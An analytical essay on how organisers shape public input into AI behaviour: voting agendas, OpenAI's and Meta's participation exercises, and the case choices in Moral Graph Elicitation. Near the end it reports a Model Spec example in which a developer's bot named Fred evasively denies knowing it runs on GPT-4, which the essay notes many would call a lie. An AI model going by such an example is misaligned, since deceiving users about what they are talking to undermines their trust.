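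Part of the explanation may be that people often see the options as lying along a line. Preferences are single-peaked if each person has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Answering, referring and refusing could form such a line, from most to least permissive. The third bloc's ranking doesn't fit, because it puts the two extremes ahead of the middle. If this bloc ranked refusing first, referring second and answering last, referring would beat each of the others by two to one, and the order of the pairwise votes would no longer matter.

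Discussion seems to move people in this direction. List, Luskin and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* with data from Deliberative Polls, in which a sample of the public answers the same questions before and after discussing an issue. Preferences were closer to single-peaked after the discussion. The change was larger on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively, and growing agreement did not fully explain it. How a chatbot should phrase a refusal is not a very prominent issue, so discussion might help there. But it can help only if participants come to see the question along the same line, and they may not if they disagree about whether it concerns safety, freedom or privacy.

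Together these replies greatly weaken the argument from cycles. They have no bearing on case mix, because people with orderly preferences can still want one thing in medical cases and another in cases of distress. It is less clear whether they apply to the conflict between premises and conclusions. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that this conflict disappears if people can be lined up so that, on every proposition, those who say yes all stand on one side of those who say no. In the example about alerts, the majority answers would have been consistent if the third bloc had rejected both premises. List and Pettit suggest that deliberation might bring people into such a line, but the Deliberative Poll study measured how people ranked options, not whether their answers to propositions lined up in this way.

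The agenda can change the result even when a group's preferences are orderly. Suppose the organiser first asks the revised blocs, "Should the chatbot always refer these users to a professional?" This question groups answering with refusing, so the first and third blocs may both vote no, each hoping its own favourite will win the next round. Referring is then eliminated, although it would have beaten either answering or refusing in a head-to-head vote.

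Charles Plott and Michael Levine used groupings of this sort in a large flying club they belonged to, whose members were to meet once and choose a fleet of aircraft by majority vote. As they describe in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about the rest. Plott and Levine had a chance to shape the agenda, so they designed a sequence of votes to produce the fleet they wanted, and the club chose it.

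A single meeting can't show what the club would have chosen under another agenda, so Plott and Levine also ran laboratory experiments. They paid participants according to what the group chose, which let them set everyone's preferences in advance and predict the group's choice under a given agenda. In an earlier version, *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (1975), they had claimed that the agenda's influence was systematic enough to model mathematically. By 1978 they concluded that, within some range of circumstances, one can control a group's decision by controlling its agenda alone. They added that nobody yet knew how wide that range was.

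People given such control tend to use it. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy had committees vote on a known series of proposals one at a time, and the chairs arranged the order in their own favour. Members traded votes, which favoured the early proposals, but they did little to punish the chairs.

None of the main AI exercises works like this. In 2023 participants voted on each statement separately, and in 2025 they ranked all the replies to a message together. Klingefjord and colleagues did collect judgements between pairs of values, which could in principle form a circle, but they did not eliminate values one vote at a time. Order matters more in the development of the model as a whole. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a series of decisions on which the public could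 have a say, first whether to build a system for a given use, then its data, labels and training objectives. According to the paper, a small number of people currently make many of these choices centrally. By the time a company asks the public how its chatbot should reply, its earlier decisions have ruled out some answers.

### Take it or leave it

The last mechanism needs only one proposal and one vote, without a cycle or a carefully chosen sequence. Suppose a company measures how readily its chatbot intervenes when a user seems unwell, on a scale from 0 to 10. The present setting is 0. The median voter, with half the public wanting a lower setting and half a higher one, wants 4 and dislikes a setting above 4 as much as one equally far below it. The company prefers a high number and asks the public to either approve 8 or keep 0. The median voter finds 8 no worse than 0, and everyone whose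 ideal is above 4 prefers 8. Any proposal up to 8 can therefore pass, even though 8 is twice what the median voter wants.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out this logic for public spending. Their typical agenda setter is a school superintendent who asks local voters to approve a budget and who may sincerely believe that more money for schools is good for the town. Voters can't hold out for a smaller budget because nobody else is allowed to propose one. If *q* is what happens when they say no and *m* is the median voter's ideal, the most the setter can get, for voters with symmetrical tastes, is

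$$x_{\max}=2m-q \qquad (q<m)$$

A worse fallback strengthens the setter's position. With a fallback of 0 the company can get 8, with a fallback of 2 it can get only 6, and with a fallback of 4 or more no increase will pass. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that many voters could be better off if a school board could raise some tax without their approval, because it could then no longer threaten them with having no schools. They proposed testing the model in Oregon, where school boards needed voters' approval only for spending above a legal limit. That limit depended on what each district had spent in 1916, so neighbouring districts could face very different fallbacks for reasons unrelated to present opinion.

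The preferences in this model are single-peaked from the start, so the setter's position is just as strong even if Mackie is right that cycles are rare, and even if deliberation makes everyone's rankings perfectly orderly. Competition does weaken it, because 4 wins if anyone can propose it as a direct rival to 8.

A company may be in a stronger position than the superintendent, who had to accept the fallback set by law. The company decides how its chatbot will behave if the public says no, and it can make that outcome unattractive or leave it vague. But Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the setter knows the voters' preferences exactly. A company would have to estimate them from pilots and surveys, and would risk losing the vote if it asked for too much.

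No major exercise has yet asked the public for a single yes or no to a finished rule. OpenAI's participants never voted on the amendments that came out of their rankings. The 2023 votes on separate statements came closest, since a participant who found a rule too strict could only agree, disagree or pass. Other participants could add a milder version, but people would have voted on it separately instead of choosing between the two. Both versions could have reached the final list if enough people preferred each to having no rule.

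## Which subjects are open to the public at all

Choosing the subjects is the organiser's broadest decision, because the cases, wording and answers can only concern those subjects. OpenAI explained its choice in unusual detail in 2023, when it published a list of subjects for its grant programme, a reason for the limit and some examples of what it was leaving out.

### OpenAI's eight questions

According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), the programme's announcement, each of the ten teams that won $100,000 had to involve at least 500 people and report by 20 October. The rules under discussion had to stay within the law. OpenAI asked teams to address one or more of eight questions, shortened here:

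- How far should an assistant adapt to a user's tastes and preferences?
- How should it answer questions about the views of public figures?
- Under what conditions, if any, should it give medical, financial or legal advice?
- In which cases, if any, should it offer emotional support?
- Should models that can interpret images identify people's gender, race, emotions or names from them?
- When someone asks for a picture of "a CEO" or "a nurse" and gives no other details, how varied should the people in the pictures be?
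- What principles should guide AI on subjects that involve both human rights and local culture or law, such as women's rights, and should its answers vary from place to place?
- Which kinds of content, if any, should developers restrict?

Several of these are hard questions, and the words "if any" allow participants to answer "never", so the public could have said that chatbots should stay out of emotional support. But all eight ask how a model should behave once people are using it. OpenAI said it had limited the grants to model behaviour because this makes A/B tests possible, in which some users get a model changed to follow the public's recommendations, others get the original, and researchers compare the results. It acknowledged that a democratic process could also cover AI's economic impact, the distribution of its benefits, and guidelines for using it in various settings. By naming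 these subjects, OpenAI at least made their omission visible, unlike the unspoken grievances that interested theorists of nondecisions.

The announcement also said that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight" and presented the grants as a step towards it, but none of the eight questions was about deployment.

### What the ten teams asked

Applicants could also write their own questions. At least five of the ten funded teams went beyond the list, but most of them still asked how a chatbot should reply.

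Four teams used a subject from the list. *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024) describes a University of Washington team's work on requests for legal advice. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) says a Harvard team asked about personalisation. The other two teams combined listed subjects with their own. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and Irwin, 2023) reports policies on medical advice, which was on the list, and on wars and conflicts, a subject the team added. The Recursive Public team, which included the think tank Chatham House and the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan, let participants propose an agenda, then used OpenAI's question about human rights and local culture almost word for word.

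Three more teams worked outside the list. The Meaning Alignment Institute wrote its own cases, including one about abortion. The Philippine news organisation Rappler asked a very broad question, "How should AI systems behave?" The Ubuntu-AI team worked with African artists to build an image-generation platform designed to trace each picture to the artists whose work contributed to it, so that they could be credited or paid. At least five teams therefore worked outside the list, and there may be more, because Moats and Ganguly describe the remaining three mainly by their methods.

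Only Ubuntu-AI and Recursive Public clearly dealt with subjects other than model behaviour. OpenAI funded both, which counts in its favour, and team members told Moats and Ganguly that the company did not try to steer projects after funding them. But one team said OpenAI preferred statements written as principles about what an AI should or should not do. This format can narrow what the public can discuss without explicitly excluding any subject. For example, someone who fears that nurses will lose their jobs to chatbots can't easily turn that fear into an instruction to a chatbot. Moats and Ganguly found that most teams asked people for solutions rather than problems.

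The choice of subject also affects how successful a method looks. At the teams' demonstration day, recorded in OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), one presenter said it was unclear whether his team had found broad agreement because its process worked or because it had picked an issue that wasn't very contentious. The team planned to try the most contentious issues next. Konya and colleagues measured 75% to 81% support for the final guidelines on medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts, so agreement did not depend on an easy subject. It may still have depended on the form of the question, since people who disagree about a war can agree that a chatbot should describe it fairly.

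### What other companies have opened to discussion

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has run the longest series of company forums. Participants read or watch briefing materials, discuss proposals in small groups, question experts and complete surveys before and after. Meta lists these four on AI and related products:

| Forum | Participants | Guiding questions, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, October 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | What principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users? |
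| Generative AI, October 2024 | 887 in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa | How should AI agents offer proactive, personalised experiences? How should agents and users interact? |
| AI agents, November 2025 | 503 in India and the US | How should agents be used? Where do users see the most value in them? |
| Wearables, November 2025 | 550 in India and the US | How will expectations of privacy change? Who should decide the rules? |

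*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) lists the agenda for the first of these, which had 38 proposals under twelve questions. Participants considered whether chatbots should tell users that they are bots, discuss topics that some people find offensive, seem human or take part in romantic relationships. Two of the questions were about whether chatbots should draw on a user's past conversations and online activity. Those two affect a company's commercial interests more directly than most of OpenAI's list.

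The surveys covered more subjects than the proposals. Participants rated, for example, whether chatbots would make students lose the ability to think critically and whether automation was saving companies time and money. More than 70% in Germany, Spain and the US agreed that automation was producing these savings, but the agenda included no question about who should benefit from them. Meta and its partners therefore measured some opinions about AI's wider effects without asking participants what anyone should do about those effects.

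One aim of Meta's 2024 forum was to "push the boundaries" of the topics open to public input, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. Its two main questions still concerned how AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, should deal with that user. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes the next exercise, which five other firms, including Microsoft and PayPal, joined and which covered guardrails and user controls. The question of where users see the most value assumes that they see some, though participants could still express caution about letting agents handle high-risk medical and financial tasks. The question about who should decide the rules for wearables is the only one in the series that concerns authority over a technology as well as its design.

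Meta considers a topic suitable if it is significant, involves difficult trade-offs and affects a whole category of governance instead of one product. A policy on when to release powerful models seems to meet all three, so these criteria don't explain why the forums have focused so much on the user's experience.

OpenAI's 2025 exercise restricted subjects less strictly. The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, and OpenAI's own platform-level rules outrank instructions from software developers and users. OpenAI said that public input would be valuable at every level, but that changes would be "less likely to be adopted the higher up the hierarchy they go". Participants could therefore comment on replies governed by a high-ranking rule but had little chance of changing the rule.

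OpenAI had reason to be cautious, because the participants' answers could not reveal some of the risks its internal reviewers considered, such as whether a permissive rule would enable mass manipulation. Someone ranking four replies to one message cannot easily judge what would happen if a million people sent it. But public consent would matter most for the highest rules, because users cannot override them.

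Neither Anthropic nor Google seems to have run a comparable exercise on the documents that now guide its models. Anthropic's 2023 exercise came before its current constitution, and Google DeepMind's 2026 study was about safety policy instead.

Exercises without a company sponsor can have quite different remits. In October 2025, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from a Colorado law on AI. They considered what the state should require of companies, a subject Meta's forums had hardly touched. The law deals with algorithms that make predictions and decisions, so the remit left out chatbots.

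### What people raise when the subject is open

Exercises that let participants name the subject can show whether the narrower remits left out anything people cared about. One such exercise, Recursive Public, opened by asking what should be "top of the agenda" as humanity develops and deploys AI, according to mySociety (2024), a British civic-technology charity. Participants wrote statements and voted on one another's.

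*Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports 389 statements. Many were about sharing the benefits of AI, its energy use, the power of the companies that make it, and whether developers who train models on people's data should get their permission and pay them. Participants agreed by 68 votes to 5 that governance should consider energy demands and physical infrastructure, and by 42 to 4 that "We need less discussion on how to moralise AI". They also raised the pursuit of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and the team said at the OpenAI demonstration day that statements about it were divisive.

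None of these subjects appears among the eight questions, and OpenAI had explicitly excluded the distribution of benefits from the grant. The exercise shows that some people had these concerns, but not how common they were. Its international group of 528 people chose to take part after hearing about it through newsletters, social media and professional contacts. About half lived in the UK, half worked in or around AI, and roughly two thirds were men. A random sample might have put jobs or fraud at the top and hardly mentioned energy.

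In the team's second discussion, by contrast, the question was fixed. A youth group of 327 people discussed whether AI should follow universal principles or adapt to local culture. Devine and colleagues used a language model to sort 54 of the statements into three themes. Twelve statements called for careful regulation of AI and took no position on the question. These had the most support, with 186 votes in favour and 13 against (93%), compared with 77% support for the statements favouring universal principles and 71% for those favouring local adaptation. Calls for careful regulation are easy to support, which probably explains part of the difference, but more than a fifth of the sorted statements were about something the organisers had not asked about.

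Organisers may also fail to anticipate a concern, even when they are looking for one. Moats and Ganguly held a small, informal discussion with teachers in Kolkata, expecting them to object that ChatGPT's quiz questions were culturally foreign. The teachers didn't see this as much of a problem, but one worried that if teachers across the country used the same program, students would learn to predict the questions. Moats and Ganguly attributed their expectation to their academic background.

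A company can take part in a broader exercise without promising to do what participants want. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* describes a June 2023 exercise in which 1,000 demographically representative Americans submitted and ranked statements about making AI safe for the public. OpenAI agreed only to consider the results and respond. Anthropic also made no promise to do what participants wanted in its similarly broad 2026 study of Claude users' hopes and fears.

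By late 2026, AI companies and governments were debating whether to release the strongest models at all. The companies had not asked the public that question in the exercises they ran, although OpenAI had called for public oversight of such decisions three years earlier.

### Participation washing, or asking only what can change?

Critics call it participation washing when an organisation uses limited public involvement to make its decisions look more democratic than they are, or to hold off regulation. OpenAI named this danger in its 2023 grant call and said the grants should complement government regulation, not replace it. Moats and Ganguly argue that if developers settle a model's purpose beforehand, the process will be "participatory in name only", though they do not doubt the organisers' good intentions. They also quote Marci Harris of the civic-technology organisation POPVOX, who called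 exercises with nothing at stake "market research".

The critics can point to British public hearings on nuclear power in the 1970s, which required particular kinds of evidence and so sidelined activists whose argument was about economics rather than safety. People could speak at length and still not have their main objection considered. An exercise that only lets people rank a chatbot's replies may likewise exclude objections to the company's use of data.

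Lazar and Manuali mention the related charge of "democracy-washing" but judge the projects on their own terms, whoever paid for them. That seems fair, since a company's interest in a convenient result does not show that it got one. The remit is better evidence than the motive, because anyone can compare it with what participants say when they can choose freely.

Organisers can argue that a panel should be asked only about things its answer can change. One of OpenAI's criteria for judging applications was "actionability", the degree to which the results can guide action. Asking the public about the future of work may raise hopes that a chatbot team cannot meet, while a narrower discussion can lead to a change. Meta says its forum on bullying in virtual reality played a direct role in adding a tool that automatically detects speech and helps mute it.

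Recursive Public provides some support for this reply, even though its organisers wanted participants to set agendas. In the open discussion, 307 of the 389 statements reached at least 70% agreement. In the youth group's discussion of local culture, Devine and colleagues count only 2 of 51 statements that did. A company learns much more from finding out where people disagree about a specific rule than from hearing that nearly everyone wants the benefits of AI to be shared. The Recursive Public team concluded that open agenda-setting should lead to narrower discussions, connected to decisions that participants care about.

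The need for specific questions does not limit them to how a chatbot should behave. "Should the company delay a model if outside testers cannot rule out serious harm?" is at least as specific as asking when a chatbot should offer emotional support. A company cannot set a country's tax policy, but it can decide when to release a model, what data to keep and whether to pay the people whose work it uses. When a company says that a panel's answer could not change these decisions, it may mean only that it has chosen not to let the panel influence them.

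Actionability also explains less about the 2023 remit than it first appears to. The results were not binding, and OpenAI said that the specific answers mattered less than improving the process. Several teams told Moats and Ganguly that they had the impression the company was not very interested in the results. OpenAI would have been as free to ignore a recommendation about sharing benefits as one about medical advice. The need for A/B tests is a better defence of the remit, because the programme was meant to compare methods and a change in a chatbot's behaviour is easy to test. It is a weaker reason to keep the same limits once the purpose is to guide policy, because some policy decisions, such as whether to release a dangerous model, cannot be A/B tested.

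## Three cases standing for all of morality: abortion, parenting and weapons

An organiser who has settled the remit still has to choose the cases, and a method called Moral Graph Elicitation depended on very few of them. The Meaning Alignment Institute, one of the ten teams that OpenAI funded in 2023, wanted to find values for a single chatbot that Republicans, Democrats and eventually people all over the world could consider wise. It started from three messages that someone might send to ChatGPT:

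- Abortion: a girl who describes herself as Christian writes that she is "considering getting an abortion" and asks what she should do.
- Parenting: a parent whose ten-year-old son spends all his time at the computer instead of doing his homework asks, "How can I make him behave properly?"
- Weapons: someone asks, "Can you describe what weapons the Jan 6th rioters used?", meaning the crowd that stormed the US Capitol in 2021.

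The team wrote the three cases and intended them to be divisive. Each of the 500 participants picked one, so their choices determined how often each case was used, but they couldn't add cases of their own.

### From a slogan to a values card

The participants were representative of the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked a case, and a chatbot running on GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, asked them what ChatGPT should consider when replying to it. The median participant finished in 15 minutes.

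People tend to answer such a question with a slogan or a rule, so Klingefjord and colleagues instructed the chatbot to look for the value behind the answer. It could ask what good the rule protects, when the participant had lived by it, or what someone they admired would pay attention to. The team defines a value as something a person attends to when making a choice and cares about for its own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it allows an intimate conversation, but only the intimacy counts as a value.

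The chatbot then wrote a values card, with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. Participants could ask for changes, and 97% of them ended up with a card. Software merged cards that seemed to express the same value.

In one published interview, a participant first told the girl not to have the abortion because she "would be committing murder". Under questioning, she recalled that in college she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion herself. The chatbot wrote her a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted it only for Christians, since encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users", and she agreed to it, repeating her condition. But the institute was aiming for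 one model for everybody, and her condition does not appear on the card.

Participants then compared values. Each read three short stories, written by GPT-4, about people who had moved from one value to another, and said whether each person had become wiser. One story in the parenting case was about someone who moved from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity". If most participants who judged a change thought it had made the person wiser, the team drew a link from the old value to the new one. The finished moral graph had 85 values and 100 links.

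The team used PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders developed to rank web pages, to find the winning values. It passes support along a chain of links, so if some participants judge value A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, the votes for A also raise D's score. This only makes sense if the links don't form a loop. The team found one small loop and ignored its links.

### What an auditor can trace

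By its formal definition, a moral graph contains the method's two inputs, *S* and *U*, as well as its three outputs, *C*, *V* and *E*. Each part has its own origin:

| Part of the graph | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| *S*, scenarios (the cases) | The research team |
| *U*, users (the participants) | Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies |
| *C*, moral contexts | A language model, working from the scenarios |
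| *V*, values | Participants, through interviews with a chatbot that wrote the cards |
| *E*, links between values | Participants' votes on stories written by a language model |

The team calls the graph auditable because anyone can trace a winning value back to what individual participants contributed. For example, an auditor could trace "Igniting Curiosity" to the interviews behind it. But the homework case can't be traced to any participant, because the team chose it.

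The contexts are harder to trace to the three cases. One is "when the user is in distress", although none of the three messages mentions distress. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report on the exercise, *OpenAI x DFT*, a language model generated these labels from each case, and participants saw them when they voted on the links. Nobody had suggested distressed users as a group the chatbot should know how to treat. This label most likely came from the abortion case, though the girl writes only that she is considering an abortion and wants advice. Participants who thought the label was wrong could vote against a link, but they couldn't replace "in distress" with "undecided".

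These labels are how values from the original cases get applied to new conversations. When the team demonstrated the graph, a language model labelled each moment of a new conversation about a child who didn't want to take his prescribed Ritalin, a subject none of the cases covered. Software then matched each label to those already in the graph. If a man is panicking about his debts and the model labels him "in distress", the reply he gets may be shaped by what participants thought a pregnant girl needed. It might serve him well, but the people who endorsed the value weren't thinking about anyone like him.

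### Cases that nobody could pick

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that people who take on a new role, such as parent or doctor, develop values specific to it, and that these are more than general rules applied to a new field. Their examples from medicine are bedside manner and informed consent. If they are right, their own graph, built from three cases, probably lacks many of the values that matter elsewhere. Nobody knows which ones, but a few invented cases suggest where they might be found.

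In a case about end-of-life care, a woman might ask whether to let doctors switch off her unconscious father's ventilator. Participants might have talked about how to speak for someone who no longer can, or when it is right to give up hope. An interview about homework probably wouldn't bring out either topic.

None of the three cases puts a chatbot in a chain of command, which is surprising because such situations were part of the Meaning Alignment Institute's reason for doing the work. Its *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, which set out the design in August 2023, warned that language models would replace people in military, political and financial chains of command. Some of those people have used their judgement to disobey, including military personnel who refused to launch nuclear weapons. A case about military use might have an officer ask for help in choosing targets when some of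 the intelligence looks wrong, but even the weapons case is a request for facts about a riot. All three cases are opening messages from a member of the public, although the team's definition of a scenario also covers later points in a long conversation and requests that other software sends to the model.

A worker might also ask whether to join a strike that her colleagues have called. Participants might have raised loyalty to colleagues, or her duty to a family that depends on her wages. The method may be less suited to this case, because the institute designed it for questions with an answer that everyone can accept and meant the interviews to filter out one group's goals against another. It expected power struggles to appear as circles in the graph, and proposed removing the links involved. Her personal dilemma could still have produced cards about loyalty or courage. But if participants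 had divided over whether a chatbot should favour strikers or employers, the graph would have contained no recommendation, and the model would have had to use its own discretion.

The choice of cases also affects whose experience counts. Klingefjord and colleagues wanted to know whether their method could find expertise without anyone naming the experts. They identified 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in 22% of them. As more votes came in, it rose to the top of the PageRank results, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly. This is promising, since the method gave these participants no extra weight. But their experience was relevant because one of the cases was about abortion. A sample of 500 Americans must also have included people who had sat with a dying parent,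 and probably some who had been on strike, but none of the cases gave them a reason to draw on what they had learned.

The missing cases might still have made little difference, if participants had answered them with much the same cards.

### Do values carry over from one case to another?

Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether values drawn from one case also apply to the others. After the interview, each participant saw a selection of cards from all three cases and marked the ones that would be wise to apply in the case they had picked. Participants endorsed cards from their own case 38.2% of the time and cards from the other cases 38.3% of the time. The team took this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations.

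The two figures are almost identical, but the way the team selected the cards makes them much less informative. According to a footnote, the software first gathered the 12 cards with the highest endorsement rate so far and the 12 newest. It then showed the participant the six that most closely resembled their own value. A participant who had written about listening to the pregnant girl would therefore be more likely to see a parenting card about listening to the boy than one about discipline.

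An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose 4 of 20 parenting cards suit the abortion case, and participants endorse 38% of the suitable cards they see and 5% of the unsuitable ones. If they saw parenting cards at random, they would endorse about 12%. If the software showed them only the four suitable cards, they would endorse 38%, and parenting cards would seem to work as well as any others. The test would not detect that four fifths of the values fail to carry over.

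The result is weak evidence that a few cases can supply values for many situations. If participants had rejected most cards from other cases even after this selection, that idea would have been seriously doubtful.

A stronger version of the test, with cards chosen at random, would still not show that the choice of cases was harmless, because every card came from the same three cases. The test can show whether a value from the parenting case is acceptable in the abortion case, but not whether the ventilator case would have produced a value that appears on no card or put a different value at the top of the graph. A card about patient listening may suit almost every chatbot conversation, and people may still need other things from a chatbot that nobody thought of while discussing homework. To find out, the team would have had to give new participants a different set of cases and compare the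 two graphs.

Two of the team's aims are also in tension. The team wanted values specific enough to guide a reply, and criticised the principles in Anthropic's public exercise as vague. It also wanted values that would work in situations nobody had discussed, and noted that it could adjust how specific the chatbot made the cards. Broader cards make the choice of cases matter less, but they also give a model less guidance.

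### Two control studies

For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two studies on Polis, the voting platform that Anthropic and CIP had used. Each had 300 participants, representative of the US in the same way as the main sample. One study repeated Anthropic's request, "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!", and began with 25 comments from that exercise. The other asked how ChatGPT should respond to questions like the pregnant girl's, and began with 25 first replies from people who had discussed the abortion case in the main study.

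One group considered a chatbot's conduct in general and the other considered a single situation, but the groups also saw different opening comments, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of case. If the abortion group had put more weight on compassion, the reason might have been the girl's message or the several comments about compassion already on the page. Separating the two effects would take at least two more groups, one given the general question with the abortion comments and the other given the abortion question with the general comments.

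The team compared how participants felt about the process, but not the values that came out of it. People who had gone through Moral Graph Elicitation rated it higher on every relevant question. Each study has its own Polis report, and such reports normally list the statements and the votes on them, so a reader should be able to compare the values. For example, a reader could check whether support for neutrality was weaker among people who had a pregnant girl in mind. That could show a difference between the two discussions, but not whether the case or the opening comments caused it.

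The opening comments may also have put the abortion discussion on Polis at a disadvantage because they were people's first replies. The main study used interviews to get beyond such replies.

### The case for choosing hard cases

Agreement on an easy subject is weak evidence that a method works, a concern another of OpenAI's grant teams had about its own results. Abortion is among the hardest subjects an American organiser could choose. The Meaning Alignment Institute reported that Republicans and Democrats came to agree on the values a chatbot should use in its reply while still disagreeing about abortion itself. Of the 71 possible links between values that had enough votes to consider at that stage, the team dropped only two because participants disagreed about which value was wiser.

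Participants whose first replies were ideological felt as well represented by their cards as everyone else did. When the team showed people where their value was in the graph, between one that others considered wiser and one that others considered less wise, 89% said the position was fair. If a method can find agreement on abortion, it can probably do so on many less divisive subjects.

Some of the agreement may have come from the design. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and participants read no story in favour of keeping the original values. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. The team also asked what a reply should take into account rather than what it should say, because it had found that people agree much more on the first, more abstract question.

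Even if the agreement is genuine, the defence supports the method more than it supports the choice of cases. A bridge that holds the heaviest lorry will also hold lighter ones, but moral cases can't be ranked on a single scale of difficulty. Abortion is hard partly because it divides people politically. Switching off a ventilator may not divide political parties, but it can still be hard because nobody knows what the patient would have wanted. Success with abortion is a good reason to try the method on the ventilator case, but the graph would still contain nothing about ventilators.

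### The larger graph

In their 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues list as limitations the American sample, the time and computing power the method needs, conflicts over power, bias in the generated stories, and the possibility that the best values for a human adviser are wrong for a machine. They do not list the choice of cases. In its design post, the institute had also warned that the interviewing chatbot might "lead the witness" and plant values that served whoever ran the system. The team was therefore alert to the influence an organiser could have over people's answers, but did not show the same concern about who chose the questions.

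The institute thought that three cases were too few. Its 2023 report proposed a graph with 100 cases and participants from around the world, and estimated that recruiting them and running the model would cost $50,000. The institute then wanted to train a chatbot on the result and have users report cases it handled poorly, along with the values they wished it had used. These reports would be used to update the graph and train a new model. This would have let the public supply some of the scenarios, which only the organiser could choose in the first version.

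In March 2024 Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that they were already training a model on a "new, larger moral graph". This seems to have been a different kind of project. In the funding proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to generate synthetic data (examples written by a language model) based on the same theory of how people learn morally. *Research Applications*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's list of its projects, describes a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" as funded and in progress. Neither document explains how the cases would be chosen. The list also mentions a proposed moral graph on San Francisco housing policy, for which the institute was looking for teams to support.

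The Meaning Alignment Institute's newsletter archive up to August 2025 has no title announcing a second graph built from interviews with the public. A synthetic graph could cover thousands of situations at little cost, which might solve the problem of having only three cases. But it would also reduce the public's role. Under the funding proposal, people would take part only at the end, as paid crowd workers evaluating a finished model.

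## Drawing cases from a company's rulebook, from controversy or from real use

Moral Graph Elicitation relied on three cases. OpenAI's 2025 exercise used about a thousand, which answers the most obvious objection, that three are too few, but not the question of where the cases should come from. OpenAI took them from its own rulebook, the Model Spec. In an earlier study, academics had people start their own conversations and sometimes asked them to choose a controversial subject. An organiser could also take cases from records of what people ask chatbots every day. These methods produce very different sets, especially in the proportion of rare but serious messages, such as those from people thinking about suicide.

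### Twelve principles out of fifty

OpenAI had about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, and around a third lived in the US. They had to read English but could explain their answers in their own language. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, written as messages from an imaginary user. One prompt was "would universal basic income help the us economy?" and another was a request for help in talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay.

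The prompts were synthetic, meaning that OpenAI generated them instead of taking them from real conversations. Hitzig and colleagues, who released the results in January 2026 as a dataset called CoVal, explain that the prompts started from realistic scenarios about twelve principles in the Model Spec. OpenAI picked principles that it thought people could plausibly consider subjective. They fall roughly into four groups:

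- Even-handedness: "Uphold fairness", "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum".
- Accuracy: "Express uncertainty" and "Avoid factual, reasoning, and formatting errors".
- Dealing with the user: "Be empathetic", "Avoid overstepping" (doing more than the user asked) and "Highlight possible misalignments" (pointing out when a conversation may be working against the user's own long-term goals).
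- Limits: "Stay in bounds", "Don't respond with erotica or gore", "Don't facilitate the targeted manipulation of political views" and "Refuse neutrally and succinctly".

Sherwood News, in *Step aside Asimov, here are OpenAI’s 50 laws of robotics*, counted 50 rules in this version of the Spec. None of the twelve rules on the list comes from the chapter on the chain of command, which sets whose instructions take priority when OpenAI, a software developer and a user want different things. The list also leaves out the rules against lying and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them just to please them).

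It is harder to tell whether participants considered privacy, self-harm, mental health, or medical and legal advice. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has separate rules on these subjects, and none of them is on the list, but the list does include "Stay in bounds", the title of the chapter that contains them. Some prompts may therefore have touched on privacy or self-harm, but that single entry had to cover most of the chapter's nearly twenty rules, which range from biological weapons to the choice of a synthetic voice.

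Subjectivity doesn't fully explain the selection. The twelve rules include avoiding factual errors, though few people want a chatbot to get facts wrong. They don't include the rule against lying, though the Spec's position on lying is debatable. Developers can override that rule, and in one of the Spec's examples, a company doesn't want users to know that its bot, Fred, is built on OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user asks Fred about this, the reply OpenAI approves of begins "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred", which many people might call a lie. The rule on medical, financial and legal advice was also left out, even though OpenAI had treated such advice as an open question in its grant programme in 2023.

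OpenAI could have covered the whole Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the company was already collecting prompts to test how well its models followed each principle in the document. Language models helped write the prompts, and human experts reviewed them. OpenAI published them, so anyone could show them to a new panel.

### The replies and criteria on offer

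Participants ranked four replies. OpenAI had a language model list different views of the ideal reply and then write replies to fit them, so that the four would cover a range of opinion. Participants also rated six ready-made criteria, and any they added, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this).

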